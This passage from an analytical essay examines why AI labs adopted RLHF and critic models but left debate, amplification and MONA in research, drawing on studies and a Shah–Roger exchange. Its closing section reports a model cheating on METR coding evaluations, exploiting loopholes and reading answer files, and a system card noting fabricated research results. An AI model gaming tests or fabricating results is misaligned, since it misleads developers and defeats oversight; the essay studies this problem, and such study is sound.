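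Arcadia Alignment, a research group where Gould led a related study, tested whether the critic needs to improve during training. The group used best-of-N, a cheaper stand-in for reinforcement learning that samples several outputs and picks the highest-scoring one, without changing any model's weights. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution, and 20 rebuttals to each critique. Each problem required more than 52,000 calls to the model and cost around $500.

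Choosing the solution that a weak judge rated highest lowered accuracy on programming problems. Showing the judge a critique before its verdict reversed this effect, but using the most damaging of ten critiques was no better, within the margin of error, than using an ordinary one. Rebuttals improved results on programming and visual puzzles but worsened them on formal mathematical proofs.

In the Google DeepMind study's preliminary experiments, critics that did not learn alongside the generator did no better than the judge alone, so Kenton and colleagues concluded that training both together is essential. This suggests that a lab cannot just add an untrained critic's critique to its existing judge and leave out the game between two learning players, which is what makes the method debate.

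The evidence on each side is limited. Google's test used real reinforcement learning, but Kenton and colleagues describe it in one sentence and give no figures. The Arcadia Alignment experiments are more detailed, but their main analysis covered only 28 problems, and the debaters could not reason privately before writing. Best-of-N also can't select a trick that none of the samples contains, whereas a model can develop one over many steps of training. Gould and colleagues suggest that a trained critic might become useful once the generator has learned to beat an untrained one. That seems plausible and would fit Google's result.

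Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal studied when a critic improves a judge's verdict, also without training. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one model solves a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic says whether it agrees with the solution. They compared this with a version in which the first model defends its solution with no critic responding. Their score gives equal weight to the judge's accuracy on right and wrong solutions, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything.

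| Debating model | Judge | Change in score with debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points |

The last two changes are small enough to be chance. With a simpler prompt, the first pair gained only 7.3 points. In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's objections without checking them. With only five pairs, the pattern could be due to some other difference between the models, such as general ability.

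One critique gave almost all of the benefit and rebuttals added nothing measurable, so the paper proposes a shorter procedure in which a model answers, a critic comments, and a judge decides. Google's experiment with the weaker judge gives some reason to keep rebuttals during training, where a critic has many chances to learn to lie and the generator may need to respond. But for a lab that only wants somewhat better labels from a judge it already uses, the shorter procedure is the obvious first choice.

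Kenton and colleagues do not claim, in their paper or their post about it, that Google has used debate to train a released Gemini model. In the post, they describe the remaining work as research and give two priorities, reducing the critic's tricks and testing debate on tasks without clear answers. For those tasks, they suggest using a more powerful model in place of the answer key.

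## Which explanations fit the cases

The three labs made six attempts that can be compared, counting RLHF. The entries for product need are judgements, and hindsight has probably influenced them.

| Case | Champion and rank | Years of support | Best result at the time | Product need | Cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, OpenAI | Christiano, then Lowe and Leike, all team leads | 2017–2022 | Labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time | High: customers wanted GPT-3 to follow requests | Under 2% of GPT-3's training computation, plus about 40 contractors | Adopted |
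| Iterated amplification, OpenAI | Christiano, team lead from 2019 | 2017–2021 | Over 5% of book summaries scored 6 out of 7 | Some, for long documents | Labelling at every level of a tree of summaries | No known production use |
| Debate, OpenAI | Irving, team lead until 2019, then Barnes and Christiano | 2018–2020 | 89% accuracy on digits from six pixels; no success rate for debates between people | None | About an hour of a good judge's time per debate | Published work ended |
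| Trained critics, OpenAI | Leike, head of alignment until May 2024, then Trębacz and colleagues | 2021–2026 | Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on ChatGPT's own bugs | High: reviewing AI-written code | Planted bugs, expert ratings and a separately trained critic | Shipped as a code reviewer; use as a reward undisclosed |
| Debate, Anthropic and NYU | Bowman, head of the NYU group; Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, co-wrote the 2018 paper | 2022–2024 | Human judges 88% accurate with debate, 78% with consultancy | Low | By Michael's estimate, investment on the scale of RLHF | Research only |
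| Debate, Google DeepMind | Irving, team lead until 2024, then Kenton and Shah | 2019–2026 | 74.7% peak accuracy, against 72.6% with the judge alone | Growing: long tasks with no answer key | About half of each training batch, and slower training | Research as of August 2026 |

Six cases are enough to show that an explanation is incomplete, but not to determine how much each explanation matters. The cases also overlap, since Christiano appears in three of them. A good explanation should account for the two methods that reached customers as well as the four attempts that didn't.

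### Product value and weak models

RLHF and the code reviewer both solved a problem that customers already had. A lack of near-term product value therefore plausibly explains the other outcomes, and it fits debate at OpenAI best. Between 2018 and 2020 the company sold no product whose quality depended on debate between models, so even if the research had completely succeeded, there would have been no product to use it in.

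Lack of demand explains the case of iterated amplification least well. A model that can summarise a whole book can probably summarise a long contract too, and plenty of businesses would pay for that. The method's own results counted against it, because training on the upper levels of the summarisation tree added nothing.

Product need is also partly something that people discover. GPT-3's customers relied on carefully worded prompts until Lowe's team offered them something better. There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI searched as hard for a product that needed debate, so debate may seem to have had no product value only because nobody looked for it.

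Weak models are the best explanation for why OpenAI made little production use of amplification. Christiano later said he had misjudged the model size needed for decomposition by about two orders of magnitude, and OpenAI had no model that large in 2021. This explanation fits the company's trained critics worst, because CriticGPT was good enough to help paid reviewers by 2024, yet OpenAI still did not report training ChatGPT on ratings made with its help.

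Google DeepMind's two studies differ in more than model strength. Debate did little for weaker judges in 2024 and helped in 2026, but only the second study trained its debaters, so the later result might owe as much to the training as to the better model. Weak models are also an easy excuse, because any disappointing result can be blamed on them. Christiano's version of this explanation is better than most because he gave a specific number.

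### Flaws and cost

Debate at OpenAI again fits the flaws explanation best. The team found that a dishonest debater could build obfuscated arguments on demand, and its published experiments stopped there. RLHF fits worst, because OpenAI put it into its main product despite knowing that it had flaws too.

The severity of a method's flaws probably mattered less to labs than the benefits it gave them. RLHF does the most harm on work that people can't judge, but it improved ordinary answers immediately. Debate had a serious flaw on hard questions and had shown no benefit on easy ones. Anthropic's experience also suggests that the flaw was not the only obstacle, since the company kept debate in research even after Bowman and Lanham's redesign made obfuscation much less damaging.

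The explanation based on cost and engineering difficulty fits Google DeepMind's case best. Training two players at once made the work slower and more complicated, for a gain of two points in peak accuracy. This explanation fits Anthropic's first training runs worst, because the biggest obstacle there was a shortage of suitable tasks, which a larger computing budget would not have fixed.

A method can also go unused even when it is fairly easy to build. One example is MONA, which Shah's group at Google DeepMind developed. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a good final result also rewards the earlier steps that led to it, so a model can learn an early move whose only purpose is to set up a later trick. MONA stops later results from rewarding earlier steps. Instead, an overseer approves or disapproves of each step according to how useful it looks for what comes next.

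Shah wrote in a forum post, collected in *All of Rohin Shah's Comments + Replies*, that labs could use MONA in production basically immediately. His team had found it about as hard to run as regular reinforcement learning, although he expected that deciding what the overseer should approve of would be harder in a realistic deployment. His team still did not recommend using it yet, so difficulty can't be the only barrier.

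### Losing the champion

The loss of champions best fits the case of debate at OpenAI, because the company published nothing more on it after Irving and then Christiano left. But the team's last report had already recommended changing direction, so the work might have stopped even if both had stayed.

The departure of supporters explains Anthropic's case least well, because neither Amodei nor Bowman left during the experiments and debate still stayed in research. Three other cases show that work on a method can continue after its best-known supporter leaves. OpenAI used RLHF in ChatGPT after Christiano had left, and it released the Codex reviewer more than a year after Leike left. Google DeepMind published its strongest debate result two years after Irving left. In each case, other people were already working on the method and had a result to build on.

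Management researchers have studied champions in other industries since the 1960s. In *Champions for Radical New Inventions* (*Harvard Business Review*, 1963), Donald Schön drew on the history of military inventions to argue that organisations normally resist radical ideas, so a new idea "either finds a champion or dies". By a champion he meant someone willing to risk their own standing on an idea that might well fail. He reasoned from cases and didn't measure how often championed ideas succeed.

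In *Champions of Technological Innovation* (1990), Jane Howell and Christopher Higgins used interviews and questionnaires to compare 25 champions with 25 matched non-champions. The champions took more risks, tried to influence colleagues more often, and used a wider range of tactics to do it. These findings can help identify a champion, but they can't show whether having one makes a project more likely to succeed, because the study compared people rather than projects.

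Stephen Markham and several co-authors studied projects from the 1990s onwards, and their work broadly supports the idea that champions help a project win resources and survive inside a company. The evidence that championed products do better in the market is much weaker. This makes sense, because a persuasive employee can keep a bad project going as well as a good one.

These findings carry over to AI labs only in part. Most of this research concerns products or equipment that an organisation either adopts or doesn't. Debate is a way of training a product, so its champion has to persuade the people who run the training system, and customers may never notice the difference. Commercial success is also the wrong measure for a method meant to prevent harm. Every case in the table had a champion, so the table cannot show what happens without one. It does count against a simple version of Schön's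 claim in which finding a champion is enough, because the most senior person in the table ran a company that did not adopt the method.

Shah has described how hard it is to change a production system from inside. In a discussion of what ten safety researchers at a lab could achieve, he thought ten very well-chosen people might do something, but ten picked at random probably wouldn't accomplish much. His biggest objection was that almost every useful measure makes someone else's work harder. He also thought outsiders greatly underestimated the complexity of production systems and the constraints companies work under. Shlegeris, who had proposed the more hopeful view, agreed that some of the ten would need unusual political skill, but thought Shah was relying too much on the example of Google, whose production systems are more complicated than most.

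The champions that Howell and Higgins described spend a lot of effort on influence. Shah has asked how much time his team should spend on networking and building influence to get safety measures into production, but he says the team "tends to seek wizard power rather than king power". Roughly, it prefers knowing how to do things to being able to tell others to do them. If the team is good at this, Google will have a tested method available when somebody wants one, but the team will be less able to make anybody want it.

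### Substitutes that were good enough

Shah's own reason for leaving MONA out of production was that it carries an alignment tax. He saw no point in accepting that tax while RLHF, its variants, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers made it easy to get good enough alignment. He wrote this about MONA in early 2025, but the reasoning applies equally to debate, which has a higher alignment tax.

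The explanation that labs had good enough substitutes for debate and amplification fits Anthropic best. Anthropic already had Constitutional AI, which worked and was cheaper than debate, so debate would have had to outperform it. Substitutes also explain much of what happened at OpenAI. Nearly all of the book project's results came from ordinary feedback on short passages, and no debate experiment at OpenAI had done better than asking people which answer they liked.

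The same thing came up when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, asked Shah about training agents to operate a computer. Kokotajlo wanted to know why companies hadn't already used step-by-step approval if it worked so well. Shah thought agents that weak didn't need debate, since a person, or perhaps another language model, could approve each action. An overseer might approve a wrong click while booking a restaurant table, but would probably notice on the next step and approve going back. Shah expected such an agent to be a bit inefficient but usable, and took no position on whether it would beat one trained on final outcomes.

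Known answers can also take the place of debate. Shah suggested using debate to train monitors, models that watch another model for dangerous actions. Shlegeris objected that dangerous actions are rare, so developers have to make up training examples and already know which ones are dangerous without a debate. Shah replied that a lab could use debate to train a general reasoner and then ask it to act as a monitor, which might keep it from learning the quirks of made-up examples. Shah also suggested that debate could correct the labels, since some actions that developers meant to be dangerous might turn out to be harmless. Both replies are reasonable, but they give debate a smaller role than Shah first proposed.

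Google DeepMind's 2026 experiment fits this explanation worst. In that experiment, the substitute failed because the model learned to fool a judge working alone and its accuracy fell. But Google published the result only in August 2026, and two months without an announcement of production use is very little evidence about whether the company will adopt debate.

The availability of substitutes explains more of the cases in the table than anything else. It accounts at least in part for four non-adoptions, and it also explains the two successes, since the alternatives to RLHF and the code reviewer were weaker. The weakness of the models explains the second most. The two explanations are related because people could judge most of what weak models produced, so a simple method was good enough.

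However, a lab judges whether a substitute for debate is good enough by the faults it can see, and debate is meant to reveal faults the lab would otherwise miss.

### Would labs adopt debate without being asked?

Shah and Fabien Roger, another AI safety researcher, argued about this in early 2025. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, had just announced plans to spend $40 million on technical safety research in 21 areas. Shah liked many of the topics but was sad to see so little on how to build a system that does what its developer intended. He wanted more work on MONA and the original kind of scalable oversight, in which researchers train the models, among other areas.

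Roger replied, with low confidence, that it would be very hard for this sort of work to help. If a method made models more useful, labs would find and use it without any push from safety researchers. Otherwise, they would ignore it, because the case that it reduced risk would be too weak to persuade them.

Roger guessed that if debate improved the average quality of feedback, people working on capabilities would notice and start using it. He pointed out that many academics already look for ways to improve RLHF. He was more interested in whether debate could catch a scheming model or prevent subtle reward hacking that standard tests of feedback don't detect.

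Shah said he would weakly bet against debate spreading in this way. He expected that a team would have to get lots of "fiddly design decisions" right before seeing any benefit. Testing those decisions would also be slow and expensive, because debate involves training more than one player at a time. He said this was certainly true of his team's current work but might not stay true.

Their disagreement is easier to see with some notation, which is a simplification of what either of them said. Let $g$ be the improvement a lab can measure, and let $c_n$ be the cost of using debate after $n$ rounds of practice. Early safety work makes the difference when

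$$c_n < g < c_1.$$

A team trying debate for the first time would find it wasn't worth the expense and would probably give up, while a team that inherited a working recipe would keep using it. Roger could accept the inequality and still doubt that it matters, because a capabilities team that expected a large enough $g$ would fund the practice itself.

Shah had made a similar point about MONA. He thought a lab's first attempt would be bad if it waited until problems had appeared, and that a lab that had already learned how to give useful approval would do much better. So he cared more about how to produce good data and rewards than about the training code.

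The 2026 experiment at Google DeepMind partly supports Shah, because accuracy kept collapsing until the researchers limited the length of critiques. A product team with two weeks might well have stopped before finding that fix and concluded that debate makes models worse. The team would also have needed an answer key to see the more valuable benefit, that accuracy stayed high for longer.

But capabilities teams put up with fiddly methods when they expect a big reward. Shah himself gave the example of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. He thought model capability was the main bottleneck for debate, as it had been for that method until about 2024. Once models were good enough, labs invested heavily in the method without safety researchers having to urge them. If debate is also held back mainly by model capability, that supports Roger's view.

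Shah also gave his team a more than 50% chance of showing decent results from debate in some language-model domain, possibly a toy one, by the end of 2025. The team published its result eight months after that date but may have had it earlier. Mathematics with known answers is close to the kind of domain he had in mind, so his forecast was roughly right, though perhaps a little early.

Roger's argument also depends on the right people hearing about a useful result. Shah wrote in another discussion that information flows poorly in any fast-moving organisation of more than a thousand people unless the company actively works to fix it. He admitted he might be generalising from Google. One practical argument for publishing is that it gets around part of this problem.

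Roger later added a note to his first comment saying he had been at least somewhat wrong. He and Shah had also meant different things by "feedback quality". Shah saw training by debate to prevent subtle reward hacking as a central example of improving feedback, while Roger had treated it as separate and more interesting. After clearing this up, they agreed that the list of funded topics was missing some exciting work on debate.

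OpenAI's use of critic models suggests that Roger and Shah were each right about a different part of the method. A model that comments on another's work is easy to try and quickly useful, so a product team had good reason to adopt it, as Roger would expect. But even for this part, one of the people who built the Codex reviewer had spent years on Sparrow and CriticGPT. The competitive part, in which author and critic are trained against each other, requires the fiddly decisions Shah describes, and no lab has reported using it in production.

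### Reward hacking as a practical problem

Roger thought labs would become much more likely to adopt a method like MONA once they saw the failures it prevents in their own products. By mid-2026, one kind of failure, cheating, had become hard to overlook. When METR, which Barnes founded, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software (METR, 2026).

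METR was trying to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The evaluation used more than 100 coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, and METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. Under that rule, the horizon was about 11.3 hours. When METR counted the cheating attempts as successes, it rose to more than 270 hours, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*.

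The second figure is at least 24 times the first, but it lies beyond the range where METR trusts its test, so it isn't good evidence that the model could do 270-hour tasks by cheating. Still, a developer who trusted the automatic score would greatly overestimate what the model can do. A lab that used such a score in training would reward the model for cheating.

OpenAI acknowledged the problem publicly. Its communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post, and they did so despite the unflattering result. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, introduces Sol as the company's new flagship. According to R&D World, the card also reports "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". OpenAI still launched the model, so it did not treat cheating at this level as a reason to withhold it.

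This is better evidence of demand for critics than for debate. METR caught the cheating that it counted, so existing checks could find it. If a model reads the answer file instead of solving the problem, a critic that never trained against an opponent can quote the line where it does so, and a judge can confirm it in seconds. Developers can also rewrite the tests, block access to the answers, or withhold reward whenever a monitor flags an attempt, all of which are cheaper than debate and quicker to set up.

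Fixes of this kind address one exploit at a time. Roger warned that people could keep patching failures they notice in production without asking whether the training process keeps producing them. Shah gave the example of a coding model that learns to skip error checks because its programs then run faster. When errors appear later, the developers blame the difficulty of anticipating everything. They might find that a better training method leads to far fewer bugs, but only if they trained a second model with it and compared the two.

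The need for something like debate would be clearer if models learned to cheat in ways that fixed critics and monitors miss. METR's figure covers only detected cheating, so it doesn't measure how often this already happens. It also comes from programming, where tests settle many questions. Shah thinks models have become good at software engineering partly because its rewards are somewhat verifiable, and he doesn't think the rewards for alignment research are. Substitutes for debate are weakest on work of that sort, but few customers are asking for it yet. A lab that waits until its monitors fail on such work would be trying debate for the first time when it already needs it.
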